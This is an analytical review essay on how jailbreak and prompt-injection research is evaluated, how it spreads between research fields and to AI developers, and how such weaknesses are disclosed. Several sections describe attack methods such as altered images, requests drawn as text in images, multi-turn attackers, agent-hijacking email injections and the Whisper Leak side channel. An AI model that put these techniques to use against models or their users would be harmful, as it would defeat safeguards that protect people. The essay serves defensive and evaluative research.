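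The most pessimistic evidence on automated judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compares them with human ratings of 6,642 answers. In a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, many judges did little better than guessing. The classifier from HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and 58% on another's. Correcting for such errors could also change which attack looked best. On one model, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction.

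However, people rated only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results for six judges on two other sets of human-rated answers. On the first set, the same HarmBench classifier agreed with people 88% of the time, and the best judge, JADES, agreed 92% of the time. JADES agreed with people 95% of the time on the second set. The sets contain only 400 and 330 answers and don't cover the newest models.

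High agreement can still hide many mistakes. Mu's second set has 73 successful jailbreaks among its 330 answers, so a judge that always said "failed" would be right 78% of the time. The judge from JailbreakBench was right 85.5% of the time, but about a third of the successes it reported were false. Mu's percentages imply that it flagged about 85 answers, including 30 false alarms, and missed 18 real successes. The measured success rate would have been 26% instead of 22%, which is fairly close only because the false alarms and misses partly cancelled out. Another attack might produce more false alarms and no extra misses.

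The size of the error varies greatly between attacks. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), testers had a panel of five AI models check the successes that a faster scorer had flagged, and required at least four to agree. The panel upheld between 15.5% and 93.8% of them, depending on the attack and the model, so no single correction would work for all published scores. Agreement among judges also isn't proof that an attack succeeded, since the coin-flip study found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

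Sometimes a result is hard to use elsewhere because the test prompts aren't clearly harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one of the set's ten prompts on political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine may be doing what its developer intended.

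Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should make some of these tests much simpler. For example, they could train a model to keep a key secret unless someone enters a hidden phrase, then see whether an attack can extract the key. Everyone would agree on whether the attack had worked, without a judge, and researchers would know in advance that success was possible. They could also test one easily recognised kind of output at a time, such as slurs, instead of combining toxicity, copyright and dangerous instructions in one score.

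The main objection to simple tests, which Schwinn and colleagues discuss, is that they can miss the attacks that matter. Image defences that resisted tiny changes to pixels sometimes failed when the colours changed. People, not automated attacks, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past many language models. But Schwinn and colleagues propose simple tests as a complement to realistic ones, and the case for using them to compare attack methods across communities seems strong. A score from a secret-key test would mean the same thing to a vision researcher as to an alignment researcher, though it wouldn't measure how dangerous a developer's product is.

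### Attacks without defences

The 16 security surveys that Zhang examined suggest that research communities also differ in how much they reward finding weaknesses compared with fixing them. Overall, security venues had 2.10 attack papers for every defence paper, while AI venues had 1.12, even though the vision conferences leaned strongly towards attacks.

Zhang suggests that reviewers hold attack and defence papers to different standards. An attack paper only has to show that something can fail, so breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions may be enough. A defence has to withstand many attacks on many models without making the models less useful, and a later paper may still break it. A developer who reads an attack paper may therefore learn of a real weakness but not whether it affects their own model or what to do about it.

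The ratios are unreliable because they depend heavily on which surveys Zhang included. The survey of attacks made without inside access to the model cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. The survey of certified robustness, which means mathematical guarantees that small changes can't fool a model, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Together, all 16 surveys cite 1.40 attack papers per defence paper, counting duplicates. Leaving out only the first of these two surveys lowers the ratio to 1.10, and leaving out only the second raises it to 1.92.

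Zhang argues that a few outliers can't explain the imbalance because most of the surveys lean the same way. In the paper's table, 12 of the 16 cite more attacks than defences, although the text says 11. This is better evidence than the overall ratio, but many of those surveys are about a particular kind of attack, so one would expect them to cite attacks. The surveys also undercount recent work and, as Zhang acknowledges, may not represent safety and alignment research well, so they can't show whether alignment researchers favour attacks or defences. Zhang could calculate a ratio for 15 of the 21 surveys in a separate sample, and their average was higher, at 2.15. The security literature probably contains more papers on attacks than on defences, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

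A young field may also need more attacks than defences, because researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them, and defences that come too early may give false confidence. Zhang accepts this for some areas but replies that researchers have studied others, such as adversarial examples, for years. The gap between attacks and defences also widened between 2017 and 2022, though one might have expected it to narrow as the field matured.

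For language models, the data from Iyer and colleagues partly support both sides. Only about 18% of the attacks in recent papers appeared to be new, so much of the work covers known attacks. But the share of distinct attacks that hijack a system or its tools, instead of just producing forbidden text, rose from 5% in late 2023 to 16% in early 2026. Researchers are still discovering how AI agents fail, and more attack papers are probably useful there. The case for more attack papers is much weaker for image classifiers, which researchers have been attacking in much the same way since 2013.

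## Do findings about images and audio reach alignment researchers?

Many chatbots now accept pictures and speech as well as text, so a weakness in how a model handles an image can lead it to write something it would otherwise refuse to. Vision and multimedia researchers are well placed to discover such weaknesses. Nobody has counted how many of their findings reach alignment researchers. This section follows six papers by hand, which is too few to establish a rate.

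### Six findings and one later document

In June 2023, two teams showed within a week of each other that altered images can jailbreak models trained to refuse harmful requests. One result came from *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, by Carlini, Nasr and others. Xiangyu Qi, who led the 2024 paper on combining safety and security, headed the other team.

The next two papers, FigStep and MM-SafetyBench, appeared that November. FigStep showed that a request drawn as text inside an image can bypass refusal training. MM-SafetyBench measures how safely models respond to requests that come with a picture. In 2024, *White-box Multimodal Jailbreaks Against Large Vision-Language Models*, an ACM Multimedia paper, combined altered images with altered text, and *AdvWave* jailbroke models that accept audio.

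A later document can cite one of these papers, discuss the same type of weakness without citing it, or do neither. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) by Arb Research is the most useful document to check because it lists the papers under each of about 70 research agendas. The last column of the table is based on the titles of those papers.

| Finding | First on arXiv | Venue | In the review? | Similar weakness in the review? |
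|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images (Carlini and colleagues) | June 2023 | NeurIPS 2023 | No | Yes |
| Altered images (Qi and colleagues) | June 2023 | AAAI 2024 | No | Yes |
| Text drawn in an image (FigStep) | November 2023 | AAAI 2025 | No | No |
| Image-safety benchmark (MM-SafetyBench) | November 2023 | ECCV 2024 | No | Yes |
| Altered images and text together | May 2024 | ACM Multimedia 2024 | No | Yes |
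| Altered audio (AdvWave) | December 2024 | ICLR 2025 | No | No |

The absence of all six papers from the review is weak evidence that alignment researchers missed these findings. With a few exceptions, the review covers work from 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025, and five of the papers came out before then, so their age is enough to explain their absence. Only AdvWave came out in that period, and a single missing paper could easily be an oversight. Arb Research warns that leaving out a paper "is not strong negative evidence" about its relevance.

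### What the review lists instead

The review's own entries are better evidence than the six papers. It has 57 entries for red teaming, two of which are repeats. Four have titles that name image, vision or multimodal models (those that handle more than one kind of input):

- an attack on vision-language models that carries over to models the attacker can't inspect
- an attack that uses images to hijack AI agents operating a computer
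- a study of attacks on robots controlled by such models
- a broad test of multimodal models' safety and trustworthiness

None of the 57 titles mentions audio. Eight contain some form of "jailbreak", and none of those eight mentions images. One of the review's five entries on safeguards is a moderation method designed to work across several kinds of input.

So attacks through images had reached this part of the safety community by 2025, and they made up about 7% of the red-teaming entries. Whether that is too few depends on what share of that year's relevant attack papers dealt with images, which nobody seems to have counted. Titles are also a crude guide, since a paper may test images without saying so there.

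Image models are somewhat better represented in the review's list on sparse coding, an interpretability method that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable features. Judging by their titles, six of the list's 44 entries concern models that process or generate images. The numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but some alignment researchers were evidently reading or writing papers on image models. Fewer of those papers were about attacks.

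The review's stated scope doesn't fully explain this. Arb Research says the review doesn't cover security at all and leaves out misuse, which would seem to rule out most jailbreaks. Yet the review includes many papers on text jailbreaks. On the same basis, it could have included more papers on images and at least one on audio.

Arb Research's search method may matter more. It collected every arXiv paper with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, and every paper by about 120 AI safety researchers. It also went through forum posts, newsletters, a year of Twitter and several conference pages. The phrase "safety alignment", common in work on jailbreaks, doesn't match any of the three search terms, so a paper that used only that phrase would have to be found another way, such as through a newsletter or the list of researchers.

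### Does it help to know the authors?

Suppose two teams write equally good papers on audio jailbreaks, and neither paper uses the review's search terms. If one team includes someone on the list of 120 researchers, the review will automatically collect that team's paper but may miss the other. The review therefore can't fairly test whether alignment researchers prefer work by people they know, but it does show how such a preference can enter a reading list unintentionally.

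The review's mentions of the six papers' authors fit this pattern. The review omits the 2023 paper by Carlini's team but lists Carlini among the people working on red teaming. It also lists at least two newer papers that Carlini co-wrote, one on defending against prompt injection and one on why problems in adversarial machine learning are getting harder. Peter Henderson, who co-wrote Qi's paper, appears under research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The other four papers' lead authors, who are mostly from vision, multimedia or security, aren't listed.

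This section compares only two papers with four, and the review gives only "some names" for each agenda. Carlini is also one of the most prominent people in the field, so fame could explain that case as well as any link to alignment could. Carlini's team had also addressed alignment researchers directly, even in the paper's title, while MM-SafetyBench went to a vision conference. We therefore can't use these cases to separate the effect of who wrote a paper from the effect of its intended audience.

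If the pattern is real, alignment researchers would keep up with image attacks mainly through a few people who already work in both fields. They would be slowest to hear about audio attacks, since fewer people may work in both alignment and audio. A fairly easy way to check would be to take all the image and audio attack papers from one year, note which had an author on Arb Research's list, and compare how often papers with and without a listed author appear in later alignment papers that did not use that list.

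### Images in the International AI Safety Report and in system cards

In the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a summary of research for policymakers, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define general-purpose AI to include systems that work with images and audio. However, when they introduce the limits of technical safeguards, their examples are of users rephrasing requests or breaking them into smaller steps. They cite ten works on jailbreaks at that point. This comparison covers only the examples in the text, not the reference list, so it can't show whether the report cites any of the six papers.

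The choice of examples matters because policymakers are unlikely to look up the references. They could conclude that a jailbreak is a cleverly worded request and that a text filter would be enough to stop it. Bengio and colleagues, however, recommend several layers of protection, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs. These would also help against image attacks if the filters covered images.

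Developers' system cards offer more direct evidence about images. The vision section of OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 reports tests of whether the model gives an unsafe answer to a disallowed combination of text and image. OpenAI had introduced these tests with an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. GPT-5.2 did about as well as its predecessors. In the self-harm test, OpenAI's staff reviewed the apparent failures by hand and found that the automated grader had misjudged some of them. They concluded that the model met the requirements for launch and said they would fix the grader later.

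System cards thus discuss this type of weakness, but their tests may not cover what the 2023 papers found. A test might pair an unaltered photograph of a pill bottle with the question of how many pills would be fatal, so that the model has to understand the picture and the question together. In the attacks by Carlini's and Qi's teams, the image itself is altered specifically to make the model stop refusing. A model can pass the pill-bottle test every time and still fail against an altered image. A vision section in a system card is therefore weak evidence that those findings reached the developer, and no evidence of how they did, since a developer that adds image input would probably think of testing disallowed pictures anyway.

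Just before the vision section, the same card says that tests against attacks "overrepresent robustness" because OpenAI can test only the attacks it knows about. Developers therefore have good reason to care whether vision and multimedia findings reach them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) also has a page on vision. A few days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution to its alignment section that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings. The same caution applies to images. For its image generator, ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes a separate safety model that checks all text and images users submit, then the finished picture. This is a reasonable defence against harmful requests hidden in a picture, though an attacker might be able to alter an image to evade the safety model as well.

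All of this evidence comes from one company. It doesn't show what Anthropic or Google test, and it includes no tests of audio.

### Adversarial examples as a form of misalignment

Some researchers have tried to connect the two fields through theory. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) argues that adversarial examples exist because machines and people disagree enormously about which images show a given thing. On this view, adversarial examples are a problem of alignment in perception.

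They began by defining the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class, such as "cat":

PM = {x : p(c | x) > 0.9}

Here x is an image, c is the class, and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to that class. PM stands for "perceptual manifold". To collect samples from the set, the team started with random noise and adjusted it until the network gave the class "cat" a probability above 90%. Many of the results still look like noise to a person.

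The team then measured in how many independent directions these images vary, using the participation ratio:

d = (Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

Each λ is the amount of variation in one direction. If images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10² / 10 = 10. If nearly all the variation is in one direction, d is close to 1.

| Model and images | Maximum possible | Natural images | Images the model accepts |
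|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, tiny images | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| CLIP, tiny images of cats | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 |

CLIP is a model that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. It learned from a huge collection of captioned images instead of a fixed list of classes, so the problem isn't limited to traditional classifiers.

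If the "cat" set extends in almost every direction, it should pass close to almost any picture, including a photograph of a dog, so a small change would be enough to move that photograph into the set. The team quantified this with a simplified model that treats the set as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, placed at random among all possible tiny images. As the number of dimensions in the ellipsoid rises from a few to all 3,072, the expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50.

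The simplified model gets the direction right, but it doesn't explain why such small changes are enough. In the team's robustness tests, an attacker may change each colour value by at most 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values by that much gives a squared distance of only 3,072 × (8/255)² ≈ 3, so a distance of 50 is well out of reach. So either real networks have some further property that brings the sets closer to natural photographs, or the ellipsoid is too crude a picture of those sets.

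The evidence from real networks is stronger. Across 18 networks that ranged from fragile to fairly robust, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool, and images lay further from those sets, as the theory predicts. Even the most robust networks had sets with far more dimensions than natural images have. The samples began to match human perception only in the few classes where the number of dimensions came close to that of natural images. This is still a correlation, so training a network to resist attacks might separately shrink its sets and make it robust. In that case, shrinking the sets in some other way wouldn't help.

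Salvatore and colleagues also underestimate the human side of the comparison, because they use natural photographs to stand in for all the images a person would call a cat. People recognise cats in cartoons, sketches and grainy pictures too, and still see a cat after a slight change to any pixel, so the human set must be larger than the set of photographs. It surely doesn't include images that look like pure noise, so the gap is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the reported numbers make it seem.

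For alignment researchers, the main question is whether the paper uses "misalignment" as they do. Its meaning is closest to that of vision researchers, a mismatch with human perception. A classifier that mistakes a dog for a cat isn't pursuing a goal of its own. The paper claims more broadly that making an AI system behave well on all possible inputs may be even harder than solving adversarial examples, which researchers have failed to do in more than a decade. That seems a fair warning about jailbreaks, but both the warning and jailbreaks themselves are less clearly relevant to a model that might misbehave with no attacker present.

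Alignment researchers are also interested in what causes adversarial examples. Under interpretability, the 2025 review lists "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition", which attributes them to the way networks pack many features into the same neurons. That is a different explanation of the same puzzle, and comparing the two would be a natural joint project. Salvatore and colleagues cite recent surveys of alignment, so citations run in at least one direction. The review closed about three months before their paper appeared, and it is too early to say whether alignment researchers will cite the paper. The 24-month limit suggested earlier for measuring spread ends in March 2028.

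## Do developers use published research on vulnerabilities?

A few companies train the leading AI models, while many more firms adapt those models to their own products or train small ones for jobs such as detecting fraud. A leading developer employs specialists who can read attack research and change the model itself. A hospital or bank may have nobody who follows this research, and may trust its supplier to have dealt with the vulnerabilities. Evidence about ordinary firms comes mostly from surveys, while evidence about the leading developers comes mostly from system cards.

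### Firms that build on AI

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft asked developers and security staff at 28 organisations how they protected their machine-learning systems from attack. All 28 considered the subject important, but only five had a working knowledge of it and only six were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, which seems to be a mistake.) The sample probably overstates how much organisations in general knew, because 22 of the 28 worked in security-sensitive fields and ten of those were cybersecurity organisations.

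They also worried about different attacks than the researchers did. When the team asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning, which means tampering with a model's training data. Only two chose adversarial examples, which vision researchers had been studying intensively for years. Many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software from companies such as Google and Facebook had already been tested against attacks.

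For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners what attacks they had seen, what worried them and what precautions their organisations took. About 17% had seen someone get around an AI system. Only five described incidents that the researchers classed as attacks on machine learning, and two of them doubted that theirs were deliberate. With so few reported attacks, it was fairly reasonable for a firm to spend its security budget on defending against stolen passwords and malware.

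People who knew more about machine-learning security worried more about particular attacks. The number of precautions an organisation took, from zero to seven, rose with past incidents, expected risk and its experience with AI. The paper's summary of its statistical tests also links knowledge of machine-learning security to more precautions, but its discussion of precautions covers only the other factors. The precautions included documentation and incident-response plans, so a firm could take several of them without using any defence from a research paper.

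A year later, the same group studied whether attack papers describe situations that firms face. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners about what outsiders could see and change in their systems. All six types of attack they considered were possible in at least some of these systems, but papers often gave the attacker more access than firms do. For example, some attacks with adversarial examples require full knowledge of the model and a way to submit inputs, but only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders both. For attacks that don't require a view of the model's inner workings, 34.6% gave outsiders the necessary access.

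The survey also found a mismatch in the number of queries, or inputs an attacker may submit. Eight of the 11 attacks in a published comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set a limit in that range. The mismatch is smaller than that figure suggests, because about 24% of participants allowed more than 1,000 queries, which is also enough for these attacks. Still, a practitioner could reasonably conclude that a typical poisoning paper, in which the attacker controls 10–30% of the training data, has little to do with their firm's system.

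Participants' knowledge of AI security had no effect on how much access their firms gave to outsiders. One likely reason is that access depends on the firm's business. A firm that sells predictions has to let customers submit data, however much its engineers have read about security. The survey also provides little information about firms that build on chatbots, because Grosse and colleagues didn't send it to people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. But nearly half of the participants adapted models made by others, so their products could inherit weaknesses that only the original developer was able to fix.

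There is little newer evidence. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals about their concerns and 15 students about learning through hacking exercises. They recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so even these findings may date from then. Seven of the 12 said they kept up with security trends, mostly through X and LinkedIn. One followed papers from the SaTML conference.

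Professionals with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on AI, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. But the team ran six such comparisons on 12 people, and only the one about privacy would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests.

Awareness therefore seems to go with concern, but the evidence that it changed what firms did is weak. The 2022 survey suggests a link between awareness and precautions, and the 2023 survey found no link between awareness and access. All of these studies also looked at a single point in time. Nobody seems to have followed firms from before they learned of an attack until afterwards, which would be a much better test.

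### What OpenAI and Anthropic test against

The leading developers know about attack research and use some of it. In September 2026, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Both cards describe tests against text jailbreaks and prompt injection, and both report results from Gray Swan, a company that organises public contests to attack AI models. Two of its founders, Andy Zou and Zico Kolter, helped develop the automated jailbreak of 2023.

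| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Internal: a fixed set of prompts written by attacking models, and attackers that adapt over a conversation | Internal and external tests of the safeguards against misuse for hacking |
| Prompt injection, internal | GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | 110 tasks in a web browser |
| Prompt injection, external | Gray Swan's benchmark | Gray Swan's benchmark and its automated attacker, Shade |
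| Outside papers cited on prompt injection | None | The paper behind the benchmark, and the 2025 study of adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues |

Gray Swan's benchmark reuses about 1,800 attacks that people devised in the company's contests, so outsiders' discoveries can reach developers through it. The benchmark is not entirely independent, because Gray Swan created it with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and with model developers.

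OpenAI's results show why outside tests are useful. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, which are hidden in third-party material. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker allowed 15 attempts would succeed in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios. If the internal failure rate of 0.21% applied to each attempt independently, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time (1 − 0.9979^15). The comparison is rough because the two tests use different attacks, but a developer that relied only on the internal result would probably be too confident.

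Anthropic's card gives the clearer example of a published finding affecting a developer's methods. It cites Nasr and colleagues' warning that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, then reports tests with attackers that learn from their failures. On the coding part of Gray Swan's fixed benchmark, the success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.3% after 15 attempts. One of these attackers, a new version of Shade, had 200 attempts per scenario and succeeded at least once in 38 of 40 coding scenarios. With extra filters that look for injected instructions, it still succeeded at least once in 36, but the share of successful attempts fell from 57% to 13%.

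Shade had trained on the same 40 scenarios, an advantage that Anthropic says real attackers usually lack. Without the extra filters, every successful attack came through Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that answers whenever a separate filter suspects a request for help with hacking. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 requests that it answered itself. A test of the new model alone would have missed this weakness in the product.

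Anthropic has only partly applied the main lesson of the study it cites, which is to test a model with attacks designed for that model and its defenses. Gray Swan trained the earlier version of Shade against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1. The attacks in the browser test also came from work on an older model. Attacks designed for Fable 5.1 and its filters might do better.

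The examples so far cover only two companies. For Google, the best evidence is the paper on monitors for Gemini mentioned earlier, which cites the same study. But Google DeepMind helped produce that study, so the citation is weak evidence that Google uses outside research.

### From paper to system card: StrongREJECT

StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark for jailbreaks, shows how a developer can adopt outside work, change it and eventually stop reporting it. The preprint appeared in February 2024, and OpenAI included the benchmark in its system card for the o1 model later that year.

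By December 2025, OpenAI had altered the test considerably. The version described in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, combines known jailbreaks with examples from OpenAI's own tests of forbidden content, and OpenAI's automated graders judge the answers. The company also removed examples that all its models had consistently handled safely, because the benchmark had become saturated, meaning that the models' scores were too high to distinguish between them.

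Removing easy examples makes differences between models visible, but it also changes what a score means. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 examples, and all earlier models handle 900 of them safely. A new model that safely handles those 900 and 80 of the other 100 scores 98% on the full benchmark but 80% on the filtered one. OpenAI's filtered scores are therefore not comparable with StrongREJECT scores from academic papers.

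GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version of the model, did worse on the benchmark than its predecessor. OpenAI looked into the failures and attributed some to the graders. The rest seemed to reflect a real decline on some requests for illicit help, which OpenAI said it would investigate for future updates. This is much better evidence of use than a citation, since an outside test led staff to look for a problem in a product. OpenAI still released the model, though, and the card doesn't report a fix.

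OpenAI dropped StrongREJECT from the jailbreak section of its GPT-6 Astra card in September 2026, about two and a half years after the paper came out, though it may still run the test internally. The section instead uses a fixed set of prompts generated by attacking models, half of them from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Replacing StrongREJECT was sensible if nearly every model passed it, but outsiders can't rerun the new test unless OpenAI releases the prompts, so they have to take its difficulty on trust.

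### Who gets cited

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for their research on AI safety and reliability than any of six American universities, according to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI that five companies and the six universities published between January 2020 and March 2025, and classed 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

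The detailed figures cover all the generative AI papers. When a paper had authors from several institutions, the study divided the credit among them.

| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| Six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

After allowing for topic, a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1%. A few famous papers probably account for much of the gap in the averages. The data leave out citations to one OpenAI paper, on training language models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000, nearly three quarters as many as all the OpenAI papers in the table combined.

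There is good evidence that company papers are widely cited, but it doesn't show whether companies cite outside research less in return. Strauss and colleagues counted citations to each institution's papers, not the references in them, so a company with many citations could also cite a lot of academic work. The companies' lead in safety research is also largest in alignment and in testing and evaluation. These categories are too broad to show that companies dominate research on jailbreaks in particular.

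A direct test would use the cross-citation ratio described earlier to measure how often company safety papers cite university attack papers. It should include system cards, which Strauss and colleagues excluded. They also found surprisingly few papers with both company and university authors, so joint work is unlikely to make up for any shortage of citations.

### Use without citation

A lack of citations is weak evidence that a company ignored a paper, because a company can use a finding without citing it. Unlike academic papers, system cards need not credit every idea behind a test. Companies also publish little about their defences. Only four papers in the collection assembled by Strauss and colleagues deal with how companies moderate and filter model inputs and outputs, although filters are an obvious place to apply a finding about jailbreaks.

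A resemblance between a company's tests and published research is weak evidence that the company used the research. VentureBeat reported that the testing company Promptfoo found that jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time in conversations with several turns, and that OpenAI's system card for the model had no equivalent figures. The GPT-6 Astra card does report tests with attackers that adapt over several turns, and counts the model as successful only if it resists every attempt. OpenAI may have added these tests in response to Promptfoo or to academic papers about long conversations. But according to the card, the attackers came from internal red-teaming exercises, and OpenAI's staff could easily have thought of testing longer conversations themselves.

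Researchers who change jobs are probably another important route for findings to reach developers. Strauss and colleagues note that academic experts constantly move to company laboratories and back. A researcher who joins a developer can build a test around an attack from their own earlier paper, and nobody outside the company would know. One could look for this by comparing hiring dates with changes in the tests that system cards report, but most hires coincide with many other changes that could also explain new tests.

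An experiment could give a clearer answer. Researchers would collect 40 new jailbreaks of similar kinds and strength, publish 20 chosen at random, and hold back the rest until the developer's next model comes out. Suppose both groups succeed 60% of the time on the current model, but on the next model the published jailbreaks succeed 10% of the time and the unpublished ones 40%. The unpublished group's drop of 20 percentage points would reflect general improvement, and the published group's additional 30-point drop would be the effect of publication.

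If anything, this would underestimate the effect, because a developer that learns from a published jailbreak may also fix similar unpublished ones. It would also count accidental use, since a model might resist a published prompt only because the paper was in its training data, without anyone at the company having read it. The researchers would have to leave real weaknesses unreported for months, which would be hard to justify for anything dangerous. They could limit the study to harmless targets, such as getting a model to reveal a made-up password.

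Strauss and colleagues propose that accredited auditors get access to data from deployed AI systems, under rules that protect privacy and confidential information. Such data could show when an attack stopped working, but usually not why. To learn why, an auditor would need the developer's internal records of its tests and fixes, including who requested each one and what they had read or been told. It would be easier for developers to state in each system card whether the idea for each test came from a paper, a contest, a private report or their own staff.

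## What happens when researchers report a weakness to a developer?

Reporting a weakness privately is the most direct way to tell a developer about it, since nobody there has to come across the right paper. Security researchers and software companies have an established routine called coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the maker of a flawed product privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. When a flaw affects several companies, a neutral body can contact all of them. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988.

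Suppose a researcher discovers that a doctored file can take over a program for reading PDFs. The researcher sends the maker an example, and the two agree to keep quiet for a few months while the maker works on a fix. The flaw also gets a CVE ("Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures") number, a public label that helps users check whether their version is affected. If the maker ignores the report, the researcher can publish when the time is up, so the maker has a good reason to act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call this arrangement a hard-won compromise and argue that AI companies should adopt it for jailbreaks.

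### Why jailbreaks fit the routine badly

When a PDF reader has a security flaw, its maker can correct the faulty lines of code. No particular line of code makes a language model vulnerable to a jailbreak, so its developer has to train it further or add a filter, and a reworded jailbreak may still get through. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) found this argument in some of the disclosure policies they collected from 264 AI companies. OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its rewards for reporting bugs, partly because they can't be "fixed directly", and Google thought that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible.

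Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's tests of prompt injection, described in the previous section, suggest that both views are partly right. Extra filters made attempts much less likely to succeed, but a persistent attacker still got through in most scenarios.

A jailbreak may work on several companies' models. If a researcher tells only one company and publishes after that company fixes the problem, the paper will help people attack the other companies' models. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to protect, because a developer can't recall the copies that people already have.

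The biggest obstacle may be that many companies don't regard a jailbreak as a security flaw at all. Of the 264 companies, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. The policies that did go into detail treated different weaknesses very differently:

| Weakness | Policies that accept reports | Policies that exclude them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
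| Copying a model through its answers | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up facts | 1 | 6 |

When companies explained why they excluded an AI weakness, eight said it had too little demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and only two said they couldn't patch it. Google also says in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. The attacker in the PDF example harms whoever opens the file, whereas the attacker in a jailbreak is the user, and any harm falls on other people later, outside the product.

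Whether a company accepts a report can therefore depend on how the researcher describes the weakness. A prompt injection that makes an assistant reveal another customer's files is also a data-access flaw, which none of these policies excluded, but most jailbreaks can't be described as another kind of flaw.

Written policies are only a rough guide to what companies do, though. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection flaw that let attackers run commands, although its policy didn't mention AI. Policies also tend to lag behind research. In 2016, academics published the first attack that copied a model through its answers, but Google and Microsoft, the first companies in the study to explicitly accept reports of such attacks, only did so in 2023.

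### Two large sets of reports

*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) described a way to guess what people are discussing with a chatbot without breaking the encryption. Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces, and anyone watching the network can see the size and timing of each piece. McDonald and Bar Or, who both worked at Microsoft, trained software to recognise conversations on a chosen topic from these patterns. They began telling companies about the weakness in June 2025 and waited until November to publish. OpenAI and xAI fixed the problem in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other companies declined to act, and several never answered despite repeated follow-ups.

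McDonald and Bar Or report that they told 28 providers about the flaw, which would mean that one in seven fixed it. But they also tested 28 models, hosted by only 11 companies, so the number of providers may be a mistake. If they told only a dozen or so companies, about a third fixed it.

The fixes were partial, too. OpenAI and Microsoft padded each piece of an answer with random text to disguise its length. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this lowered the attack's score only from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% is perfect detection. Even so, McDonald and Bar Or think the padding probably makes the attack impractical for now.

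The case also suggests that a private report can prompt a fix when a published paper has not. In 2024, another team had described a related leak and recommended the same padding, which the internet company Cloudflare soon adopted. According to McDonald and Bar Or, OpenAI and Microsoft added padding as a result of the 2025 reports. However, few researchers could have reported the flaw as effectively, because Microsoft's security response team helped contact the other companies.

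*Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes prompt injections against AI agents that manage people's email. The team told 67 vendors, of which 22 (33%) formally acknowledged the risk, and the reports led to 16 CVE numbers. Neither an acknowledgment nor a CVE number means the flaw has been fixed. An extra check in the team's prototype blocked the attack, but according to the paper, existing email agents lacked that check and remained exposed.

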